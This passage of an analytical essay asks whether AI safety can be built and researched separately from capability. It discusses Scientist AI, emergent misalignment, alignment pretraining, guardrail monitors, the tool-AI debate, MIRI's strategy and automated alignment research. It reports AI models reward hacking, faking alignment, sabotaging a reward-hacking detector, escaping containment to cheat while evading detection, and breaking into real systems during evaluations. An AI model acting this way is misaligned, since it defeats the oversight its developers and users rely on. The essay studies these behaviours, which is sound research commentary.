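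The theorem still bears on Yudkowsky's remark that reality bites back only against false beliefs. An agent can have a terrible goal without holding any false beliefs. But a predictor asked how likely an action is to cause harm can mislead its users only by giving an inaccurate probability, and its training penalises inaccuracy. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. For a system that only predicts, this is a good argument that working properly and being honest go together. Karnofsky's suggestion that Friendliness comes "baked in" would then be partly true, but only because somebody had chosen the design for that purpose.

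LawZero says the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger systems that use the predictor to act. The training data might also contain too little information to recognise some hazards, which even a perfect predictor would then miss.

### What Scientist AI has shown so far

The results so far are mostly theoretical. Bengio and colleagues specify what the program that labels the data must achieve, but they don't provide a finished method and leave empirical tests of their assumptions to future work. LawZero's list of research includes one experiment, on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model to identify that sentence. The models did so easily, often with perfect accuracy. This may help researchers find out whether a model can detect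 that it is being trained, but it doesn't test Scientist AI.

According to Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026), LawZero had roughly 40 staff in July 2026, and its immediate aim was a guardrail that could attach to other companies' models. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. In an April interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio said that most of the techniques and data behind current models could be reused, and that Scientist AI might even be more capable. Wiblin doubted this, since AI companies would presumably be investing in the idea if it were true. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition kept the companies focused on small changes to what they already had. LawZero had raised about $35 million by then, while building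 a model at the leading companies' scale would cost billions.

Some critics doubt that a predictor would stay harmless. A reader of the LessWrong post about *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* pointed out that a program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as somebody labels its output "moves". A supporter of the proposal replied that agency comes in degrees, and that a system trained on a company's share price over several years is almost bound to become a powerful agent, while one trained on the accuracy of each answer is much less likely to. This is a persuasive argument that the second kind of training is safer. But another reader noted that if a less agent-like system needs more computing power to reach the same ability, the extra training might bring back some of the agency. Nobody has measured the size of either effect.

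*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises the problem that an honest answer can be dangerous to follow. Someone who asks how to cure cancer, for example, might get a list of steps that includes building an AI agent. Bengio and colleagues do not claim that honest answers are always safe to follow.

Bengio himself now wants to build an agent from the predictor. The agent would estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and also to satisfy a safety goal, then choose accordingly. He told Wiblin that similar mathematics would provide similar guarantees, but the published theorem does not cover such an agent. LawZero has not yet built one, so Scientist AI is so far evidence only that researchers can design a system in which safety and accuracy support each other on paper, not that such a system can compete with the models people use.

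### Learning values from human faces

Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal was an early plan for training values into a machine. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. The engineers would then build what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as fixed basic values. The more intelligent machines would learn to act in ways that made people happy.

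RLHF also trains one model using another model of what people like, but the scoring usually stops when training ends. Hibbard's machines would have kept valuing expressions of happiness themselves while acting in the world, so Yudkowsky could object that they might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

In 2012 Hibbard accepted that the idea had been a mistake. A machine that values expressions of happiness has a reason to interfere with the people who produce them. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, his paper from that year, proposed a design with two stages. A first system would only learn a model of the world, including the people in it. An agent would then use that model to work out how people as they are now would judge possible futures. Someone the AI had altered to smile all day might approve of the change afterwards but would probably have refused it beforehand, and only the earlier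 judgement would count.

The correction still had the machine learn values from people, but changed what it does with them. It also moved Hibbard towards building safety in from the start, since the first stage of his design, like Bengio's predictor, learns about the world without trying to change it. Most AI companies instead train values into a network that already has most of its abilities.

### How separate safety training is

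Teaching a model a new skill after its safety training can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, as Jan Betley and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and does not tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave no misaligned answers.

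*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later study by another researcher, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The teaching examples are the most informative part of the experiment because the code had the same kinds of flaws, but the assistant was doing what the user wanted. The model apparently picked up a willingness to harm the user from the unrequested insecure code, without anyone stating it, and this willingness spread to other subjects.

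Researchers disagree about how to describe the change. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* interprets it as the erosion of earlier safety training. An OpenAI study of the same year, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that the narrow training had strengthened patterns of activity inside the network that corresponded to a badly behaved character. It also found that training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. On either account, a developer who changes one skill may change how the model treats people in general. This counts against the simplest form of separability in design, though the quick repair shows that developers can still adjust behaviour without rebuilding a model's abilities.

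Betley and colleagues chose the bad examples themselves. Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* showed that something similar can happen when a model learns to cheat during ordinary training. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks that they knew it could cheat on. As the model learned to cheat, it also got worse on tests of other behaviour, where it pretended to be aligned and cooperated with malicious people. When asked to work on a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

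Standard RLHF made the model behave well in ordinary conversations, but it still misbehaved on more complex tasks such as programming. A developer who tested the model mainly by chatting would have thought the late safety training had worked.

Changing the instructions during training worked much better. When the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, it still cheated nearly every time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. As with Betley and colleagues' teaching examples, the effect on the model's general behaviour depended on how the context framed the action. Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider problem, which partly supports Karnofsky. A programming test that rewards cheating is an ordinary defect, and a company that fixes it to get better code may also get a safer model. But the company has to notice the defect, and in this experiment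 the researchers knew about it in advance.

Developers can also start working on safety during pretraining, the first stage of a model's training. *Alignment Pretraining* tested models of 6.9 billion parameters in scenarios where an AI could choose a good or bad action. Adding text about well-behaved AIs to the pretraining data reduced the rate of bad choices from 45% to 9%, while adding text about badly behaved AIs increased it. Post-training weakened these differences but did not remove them, so pretraining can still affect a model's behaviour after developers have tried to correct it.

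In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues instead removed text about dangerous biology from the pretraining data for models of the same size. The models remained ignorant of the subject even after a good deal of further training on it. Safety and capability were not separate for that subject, because the safety came from removing the capability, but the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

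These experiments fit Steinhardt's sliding scale better than the idea that safety must come either first or last. Developers have made useful changes at every stage, and early changes sometimes lasted longer. But the pretraining experiments used models far smaller than the ones companies now sell. All the researchers measured behaviour in tests, so they could not show that any model had acquired the stable motives the Institute wanted.

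### One model behind two products

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Mythos is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which must apply for access.

This is the clearest current example of separability in design. Anthropic made a product for the public and a product for specialists from the same network. Both have the same underlying knowledge of biology, but they differ in how much of it a customer can use. Their capability scores could still differ on subjects where the safeguards block an answer, because a test measures what a product delivers and not everything its network could do.

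The example is much less relevant to the Institute's original problem, because these safeguards mainly limit what people can do with the model. If the network had learned to deceive its users, both products would contain that network, and a filter for dangerous biology would not detect a dishonest answer about a spreadsheet. Yudkowsky's claim was about the architecture that determines a system's goals, so even a perfect external filter does not refute it.

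A surrounding safeguard can also target the model's own behaviour. LawZero's first product would estimate the harm that another company's AI agent might do and block its riskiest actions. Safety built into one system would then protect people from another system that lacked it. The Institute's old objection was that a sufficiently intelligent AI would get round any such restraint. Whether the objection applies here depends on how capable the guardrail is compared with the agent. A predictor that modelled the world as accurately as the agent did would be much harder to get round than a list of forbidden words.

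Several safeguards can be far better than one, provided they fail for different reasons. Suppose training makes a model refuse 90% of harmful requests and a separate filter also catches 90%. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past both is

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

or 1%. If the filter misses exactly the requests that the model fails to refuse, 10% still get through, and the filter has added nothing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares approaches to alignment by asking which of them would fail together. It notes that most attempts to make a system safe by design either avoid neural networks or depart a long way from how developers train leading models. That makes such systems harder to build, but it could also make them useful as a second safeguard, since a guardrail with different training may not share the main model's weaknesses. A filter that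 a company builds from its own model has less chance of being independent.

### Safety beyond the model

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that safety engineers traditionally assess a system in the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, that setting includes the road layout, the speed limit and the weather. Researchers working on leading AI models more often consider the model apart from any particular use, and ask whether it could escape human control or produce instructions for a bomb. McDermid and colleagues call the first approach "downstream" safety and the second "upstream" safety.

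In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for placing safeguards downstream of the model, because a model often lacks the information needed to tell a harmful use from a harmless one. A phishing email tries to get somebody to open a malicious link or attachment, but its text may be an ordinary message about a deadline. A model that helps to write the text has no information about where the link leads, so it would have to refuse to write any emails to be sure of refusing every phishing email. Similarly, it has no way to determine whether a student's essay question is homework.

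More intelligence doesn't solve this problem, because the missing information about a user's intentions is outside the model. A skilled, honest locksmith who teaches an evening class may still not know which student is planning a burglary. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore wanted most defences against misuse to sit outside the model, as spam filters and lists of malicious websites do. They also thought companies could detect misuse more easily by reviewing an account's hundreds of past requests than by judging each request as it arrives.

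They also wanted testers to find out what new things attackers could do with a general-purpose model, so that others could prepare, instead of asking whether it could be misused, since it always can be somehow. They thought outside organisations should lead this work, because a company has much less reason to look for misuse it can't prevent than for faults it can fix.

Anthropic's two products partly address the problem of missing information. Narayanan and Kapoor observed that most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about ordinary biology, so a model that refused them all would be useless to biologists. An application process gives Anthropic information that the model would not get from the question alone, such as the applicant's identity and employer. The safety of Mythos therefore depends partly on how well Anthropic chooses its customers, which no test of the model could measure.

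The title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is broader than their argument. They were writing mainly about misuse, and said the argument applies less strongly to problems such as bias, accidents and reward hacking. Even for misuse, they did not think aligning models was useless, and they wanted models to refuse to produce material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as child sexual abuse images. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts many of their points but objects to any blanket rule about where safety measures belong. It argues that some measures work best in the model and others in the system around it, so developers have to decide case by case.

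This is the better position, because a model keeps its tendencies wherever people use it. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio described incidents earlier in 2026 in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection. An agent that does this in one setting may well do it in another, and its developer is better able to correct the tendency than each customer is.

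Either kind of safety would have prevented the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. With a correct network configuration, Claude could have run the same commands inside a simulation and harmed nobody. Even with the configuration wrong, the break-ins would not have happened if the model had stopped when it saw signs of a real company's systems.

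## Whether safety research can be a field of its own

Anyone who wants to study the safety of AGI before it exists has to decide what to study. The Singularity Institute chose mathematics and philosophy, and in 2010 its research group was doing no practical AGI work. Several AGI researchers thought practical work should come first. They agreed that safety mattered, but doubted that anyone could learn much about it without working systems to examine.

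### Building first and theorising afterwards

In 2008 the Institute helped fund OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source AGI project. For a time he also held the title of Director of Research at the Institute, although OpenCog was the only research he directed. When he blogged about his AGI work in 2010, people influenced by the Institute filled the comments. They told him that building an AGI without a proof of Friendliness amounted to killing everyone, and that they hoped OpenCog would fail.

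Goertzel replied that October in an essay, "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)". The Scary Idea was that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design, or something close to one, will very probably end the human race. Goertzel accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity, but he objected to "very probably" and doubted that a provably safe design was possible.

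A proof about a program depends on assumptions about the machine that runs it and the physical world, and physicists sometimes revise their account of that world. The proof also needs a precise goal, and nobody knew how to define "safe" precisely enough. Goertzel thought people would pass on their values to an AGI mainly by interacting with it, which makes the result hard to guarantee. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might provably keep its original goals, but it would need far too much computing power to build. He suspected that any highly intelligent system that could run on a realistic amount of computing power would be somewhat unpredictable.

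Goertzel wanted researchers to build early systems such as artificial toddlers, robot butlers and scientists' helpers, study their ethics along with their cognition, and develop a theory from the results. People could then decide what to do next, including whether to pause. The plan relies on early systems being too weak to do irreparable harm. Goertzel thought a hard takeoff very unlikely until an AGI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and expected fairly gradual progress up to that point.

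Muehlhauser and Goertzel returned to the essay in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). Goertzel complained that people at the Institute stated the Scary Idea with great confidence but, when questioned, retreated to saying that the risk wasn't zero and it was better to be safe than sorry. He wanted the Institute to argue for the idea rigorously, repudiate it or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser conceded that the view was common at the Institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him.

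Goertzel admitted something similar in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*. He strongly expected OpenCog to turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but he could fully argue only that it might. He added that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's requires either an extremely strong argument or a lot of hysteria. That is how societies usually treat new technology, but it doesn't show whose intuition was better.

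Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, had a more theoretical reason for putting AGI first. In the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), he defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with too little knowledge and too few resources. Such a system keeps forming new goals from its experience, so its designers can't fully control its later goals by choosing its first ones. Wang therefore thought that a friendly AI would result mainly from education, and he compared demanding a safe design to requiring parents to have only babies who will never become criminals. He also thought that nobody could work out how to educate an AGI without understanding how it works, so people who couldn't build one had "no chance" of knowing how to make it safe.

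Muehlhauser answered that some of the work could start at once. Philosophers and computer scientists didn't need an AGI to study what people want, and somebody has to find that out before anyone can tell a machine to do it. Wang had also said that only more research on all related topics could improve safety. Muehlhauser asked whether this applied to research on making bird flu deadlier. Wang replied that nobody had the evidence to ask AGI researchers to slow down. A reader noticed that Wang's comparison between raising an AGI and raising a child supported only half of his position. If the two are equally uncertain, that may be a reason not to fund safety theory, but it is also a reason not to build the AGI.

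Today's language models support much of what Wang said. Developers shape them with examples and feedback, which is closer to schooling than to writing a goal in code, and developers learned these methods by working with real models. But "no chance" was too strong. The Institute's writers had identified some of the problems, such as systems that seize their own reward signal or behave well only while that serves their goals, long before researchers could test a model for anything similar. Researchers still needed working systems to measure these problems and try out remedies.

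### A tool that only shows its answers

Karnofsky had another suggestion for learning from experience safely. His second objection to the Institute, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), was that it had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would best achieve an aim, given their data. An agent then takes that action, whereas a tool shows it to a person, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and it has no reason to trick a driver who prefers another.

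Karnofsky believed that practically all software either worked as a tool or easily could, so he expected the same of AGI. He also thought a tool AGI might be so helpful in thinking about Friendliness that it would "render any previous work on 'Friendliness theory' moot". In that case, there would be little reason to train specialists years ahead.

*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012) examines the few lines of code in which Karnofsky sketched a "Google Maps AGI" for Jaan Tallinn. The program turns a request into a rule for scoring outcomes, goes through every possible action and displays the one whose outcome scores best.

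Yudkowsky called four components of this program "magical", meaning that nobody had explained how they worked. One understands what the user wants, one models the world to predict consequences, one plans by finding a good action, and one explains the result to the user.

The planner is a problem because no computer could check every possible sequence of actions. A plan with 20 steps and ten options at each step has 10²⁰ versions, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 3,000 years. Route-planning software can use shortcuts, such as exploring the most promising roads first and accepting a route close enough to the best. Yudkowsky thought a general planner would have to invent its own shortcuts. He pointed out that researchers took 15 years to prove that some position of a Rubik's Cube needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could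 solve any position in 20. A machine that improved on human work of this kind would have to do original computer science. Its suggestions would then depend on what its search could easily produce as well as on what the user had asked for.

Explaining the result is also harder than it sounds. If Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn and the user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible moves. If an AGI says that a DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, biologists may be unable to verify this. Programmers might then tell the AGI to prefer plans that people can understand and predictions that prove accurate.

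Yudkowsky illustrated how this could go wrong with an example from a LessWrong reader. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that there is none and that the patient will certainly die soon. It has predicted that the patient will believe this and commit suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true. The program only displays an answer, but it chooses that answer for its effect on the patient. Bengio's rule against rewarding a predictor for what its answers cause, proposed many years later, is meant to prevent this kind of fault.

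Yudkowsky concluded that a tool AI would need Friendliness specialists as much as an agent would. Both have to model the world and the user, so he expected them to be much more alike internally than externally. He compared Karnofsky's view to supposing that someone who optimises sales for an orange company could not do the same for a banana company. Society trains full-time specialists to price interest-rate options, and he thought judging which AI designs were safe needed at least as much skill.

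He also denied that tools were the normal kind of software. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without the user's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that need their approval, so they overestimate how common such programs are.

He has been largely right about this. Language models at first mostly answered questions, but companies now let them browse websites and run code because customers want finished work as well as advice. Karnofsky's distinction wasn't a good prediction of what developers would choose, but it is still useful to a developer deciding how much a model may do without approval.

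### Experiment or theory in advance

In a comment on Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky described how he would develop a tool AGI. He used AIXI as an example because its mathematics was precise, not because he thought it promising. The program would calculate a policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, but would have no code to carry it out. People would study the policy and adjust the program until the policy looked safe, then carry it out by other means. After enough successful rounds, they could automate more of the process. Karnofsky thought this was better than developing a theory of Friendliness first, because it allowed "experiment- rather than theory-based development".

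Yudkowsky replied that AIXI makes its predictions with a huge collection of programs that might represent the world in any way, so people can't simply print out its plans and read them. He added that even describing a plan's effects requires some information about human values. Suppose there are two ways to get his grandmother out of a burning house, and one destroys her music collection. A program with no information about people valuing music may leave the loss out of its description. If it listed every change in the world instead, the list would never end.

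This is a good argument against a tool with no grasp of what people care about. Today's language models would probably mention the music, because they have learned from human writing that people mind losing such things. A developer still has to find out whether a model mentions everything important it knows, which is a question about honesty.

Karnofsky said that ordinary programmers had repeatedly dealt with similar difficulties, though he didn't think they were trivial. He couldn't have understood Google Maps from its calculations, but its map let him see what it was recommending and why. He asked why AGI should be different. Yudkowsky answered with the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest for recommending films, whose winning entry blended 107 algorithms. He thought it would be much harder to work out why that program had recommended a film. He planned to keep parts of his own AI understandable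 to its programmers, and guessed that this might be 30% of the whole difficulty.

Yudkowsky also complained that arguing from past software easily becomes "reference class tennis", in which everyone picks the cases that suit them. Karnofsky asked for examples of existing programs whose developers had needed to prove them safe before running them. A reader suggested cryptographic software and the navigation code for NASA's space shuttle. Another reader replied that an encryption scheme with a correct proof can still be insecure, because an attacker may be able to work out the secret key from how long a real processor takes or how much heat it gives off. Developers of such systems need theory before they switch anything on, but they also need to test the real machine.

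AI companies have mostly followed Karnofsky's method. They test a model, adjust it, release it and gradually let it do more by itself. But they lack the readable policy that he expected people to check at every round. Many people now work full-time on filling that gap, for example by studying the internal activity of neural networks or designing tests for deception. Yudkowsky was right that the work would need specialists, but most of them learn by experimenting on trained models, and comparatively few work on the mathematics of ideal agents that he wanted them to master.

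### MIRI's verdict on its own research

MIRI made that mathematics its main work from 2013. In its "agent foundations" research, it studied, for example, how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, or about mathematical facts that it hasn't had time to work out. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) reports that at the meeting that October, Yudkowsky described the community MIRI was gathering as people who do research rather than influence others.

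In 2017 MIRI shifted its main effort to a more engineering-heavy programme. Its leaders hoped to find a practical basis for AI that people could align, without relying on the kind of machine learning used to train today's neural networks. MIRI did not publish most of this work. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He was unsure whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. They stopped partly because they thought they were moving too slowly to finish before somebody built AGI.

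A lack of money does not obviously explain the failure. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, and Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Karnofsky helped to run, gave it $4.38 million that year. MIRI also published some theory that it considered promising, such as infra-Bayesianism, a way for an agent to reason when the true explanation of the world may not be among the possibilities it is considering. Any agent with limited knowledge faces this problem, but solving it would not by itself be enough for a developer to know how to align a language model.

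In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI (2024) said it had made policy and public communication its main priorities. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, but the public reaction to ChatGPT and to warnings from well-known AI scientists had given it more hope of government action. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* described the aim as an international agreement to halt frontier development "for a very long time". By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier research. Its updates page is now mostly news, policy memos and offers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

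Yudkowsky and Soares had given up on their own programme, and MIRI reported in a footnote that both also thought people should not be attempting technical alignment at their current level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to find ways of making people more intelligent first, then leave alignment to those people.

In another footnote, a MIRI staff member named Lisa disagreed with the new priorities. She argued that research was still what MIRI could do best in the longer term, and that it should hire more people for experimental work. She thought technical evidence aimed at regulators and AI companies was scarcer than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A reader of the update objected to the pessimism itself. By the reader's estimate, only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches to alignment, and many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists had similarly spent decades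 looking for the ether, a substance that light was supposed to travel through, before Einstein showed they didn't need it. The objection is fair, since the failure of a small group with similar ideas is weak evidence that a problem is beyond human ability.

MIRI's experience counts against one form of separability in research, the hope that a small group could design a different foundation for AI and have it ready before anyone built AGI by other means. Because MIRI kept most of the work private, outsiders cannot tell which of Soares's three explanations is correct. Goertzel and Wang can reasonably say that the programme lacked working systems to learn from. But MIRI concluded that capability was advancing much faster than anyone's understanding of how to make AI safe, not that safety arrives along with capability.

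### Safety research that made better products

Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) from 2017 to 2020 as alignment research, and companies then used it to make products that people preferred. He thought the simplest plausible way to align a model was to have people judge its actions, perhaps with help from AI, and train it to do what they rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because the consequences of actions are hard to judge and a model might turn against people too suddenly for anyone to correct it.

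In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) still defended RLHF research, which some people concerned about AI risk by then thought had done more harm than good. Two months earlier, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which it trained with RLHF, and the product's success was attracting money to the whole industry. Christiano did not find the critics' arguments persuasive, but he agreed that RLHF research is not automatically good. He wanted alignment researchers to work on real alignment problems and to reject "a vague association" between progress in RLHF and progress in alignment.

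Commenters on Christiano's post tried to estimate the damage. One thought it wasn't crazy to attribute $10 billion of investment to ChatGPT. If total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, as one guess had it, ChatGPT's share would be between 2% and 5%. These figures are rough, and they don't show how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF rather than a better underlying model.

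Another reply to the post thought others would probably have developed RLHF if safety researchers hadn't. John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, already specialised in reinforcement learning and would probably have tried RLHF or something equally good. If so, the safety researchers did little harm by developing it, but they also deserve less credit for its benefits, which would have come soon anyway. Their early work would then have been valuable mainly for anything it taught people about the method's faults before companies depended on it.

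In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed a stricter test for safety research. They wanted it to improve safety relative to general capability, not just as a side effect of making models more capable. Suppose a safety score normally rises by one point for every point of capability. A technique that adds ten points to both leaves the balance unchanged, while one that adds six points of safety and one of capability improves it by five. Both researchers later worked on *Safetywashing*, which used correlations to identify which safety benchmarks mostly track capability.

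RLHF does well on this test if one counts only its direct effects on the model. It changed how GPT-3 responded to instructions without giving it much new knowledge, and it slightly worsened some abilities. It does less well if one also counts the revenue from a more useful product, which companies can spend on more capable models. The disagreement about RLHF was largely over whether to count such indirect effects, which no benchmark score includes.

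The test is more useful for deciding what specialists should work on than for judging which improvements are worth having. A technique that makes a model both safer and more capable may be excellent, but companies already have a commercial reason to pay for it. A safety researcher with limited time can therefore contribute more by working on problems companies would otherwise neglect.

### Safety research inside AI companies

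Much safety research now takes place in the companies that build the models. Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that some safety problems may appear only in very capable models, and that some safety methods work only on large ones, so safety researchers need to work with the most advanced models. It acknowledged that doing so might speed up the development of dangerous systems. The argument is close to Goertzel's and Wang's, though Anthropic also sells the systems it studies.

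Two of the Institute's early critics now work at Anthropic. Amodei, who in 2011 doubted that the concept of Friendliness would apply to real systems, is its chief executive, and Karnofsky joined in 2025. The company now follows their old preference for experiment over theory developed in advance, though this approach also justifies building products that it would profit from anyway.

Experience supports part of Anthropic's case. In 2012, nobody could have studied how a reasoning model cheats on programming tests, because no such model existed. Researchers need access to a capable model for this work, but they don't necessarily have to build it. METR, for instance, documented reward hacking in an OpenAI model. The best argument for building the model is that developers can change how they train it, while outsiders usually see only the trained model.

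Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence with two others in 2024. The company rejected treating safety as separate work. It announced that it would approach safety and capabilities "in tandem", advancing capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that safety stayed ahead. It planned to release no product before a safe superintelligence, to protect the work from commercial pressure. This would also leave it without complaints from ordinary users, which helped OpenAI to recognise sycophancy within days. Its staff can use the promise to keep safety ahead to guide decisions only if they have some way of comparing safety with capabilities.

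In July 2023 OpenAI created a dedicated Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out, within four years, how to control AI much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team, moving its remaining members into other research groups. Leike, who soon joined Anthropic, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

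The team's end is evidence about power within a company, not about whether safety has its own subject matter, since Leike could continue the same kind of research at a competitor. But a specialised team that needs a lot of computing power has to compete for it with colleagues whose work brings in revenue. Spreading safety researchers through the company may give them more influence over its models, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to see whether anyone is still working on problems that no customer has noticed.

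### AI models as safety researchers

The Superalignment team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run many copies of it. This was a version of Karnofsky's 2012 suggestion that a sufficiently useful tool could take over the work on Friendliness. Two studies tested different parts of that idea in August 2026.

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) that AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. For these problems, more capable AI directly helped make other AI safer, much as Karnofsky had hoped.

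The agents had a score for every failure, which helped because an agent can try a method, see whether the score improves and try again far more often than a person could. Each attempt also takes little compute when the models are small. But scoring also makes reward hacking possible, since a method might lower the measured rate of deception by teaching a model to deceive in ways the test misses. Somebody therefore has to check that a better score reflects better behaviour, and this becomes harder as the agents produce more methods.

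*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can judge research before anyone has results, by having them pick the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would score about 50% on average, but on 92 independent pairs, luck would often move that score by five points and occasionally by ten. The 60% is therefore only weak evidence that the model can judge proposals at all, especially because it was the best of several models' scores.

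In 2012 Yudkowsky discussed an AI that could do philosophy and tell people what kind of AI to build. He asked how its programmers could know that it would correctly answer questions they could not answer themselves, though he didn't call such an AI impossible. People can trust Deep Blue without knowing its moves in advance because they can see who wins the game. A safety proposal may have no comparable result for years. Even the labels in *TASTE* record what experts thought, not which proposals worked, and the 77% estimate for humans suggests that experts often disagree.

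Together, the two studies suggest that safety research most needs its own specialists for the failures nobody can yet measure. Once researchers have a reliable test for a failure, reducing it becomes much like other engineering, and AI agents can do a lot of the work. OpenAI, for example, had no release test for sycophancy until after the failed update of April 2025. Specialists had to recognise the problem and find a way to measure it, and by August 2026 sycophancy was one of the failures that automated researchers could reduce.

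On this view, specialists who solve a safety problem hand it over to ordinary developers, so the field's boundary keeps moving. Some problems may be impossible to hand over. If a model behaves well because it can tell that researchers are testing it, better behavioural tests may only make it more careful. Researchers would then have to infer its goals from its internal activity or have a theory of which kinds of training produce such goals. The Institute wanted to understand much the same thing from the beginning, although today's researchers have real networks to examine.

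Unmeasured work may also be hard to judge in any field, in which case *TASTE* would not show that safety is special. Physicists and designers of faster AI chips also have to choose between proposals before seeing results. Researchers could test this by giving the same models 92 pairs of proposals for making AI more capable, labelled by equally experienced experts. If the models did just as badly, they would be weak at judging research in general. If they did much better, that would be good evidence that safety research requires a kind of judgement that models do not gain by becoming more capable.
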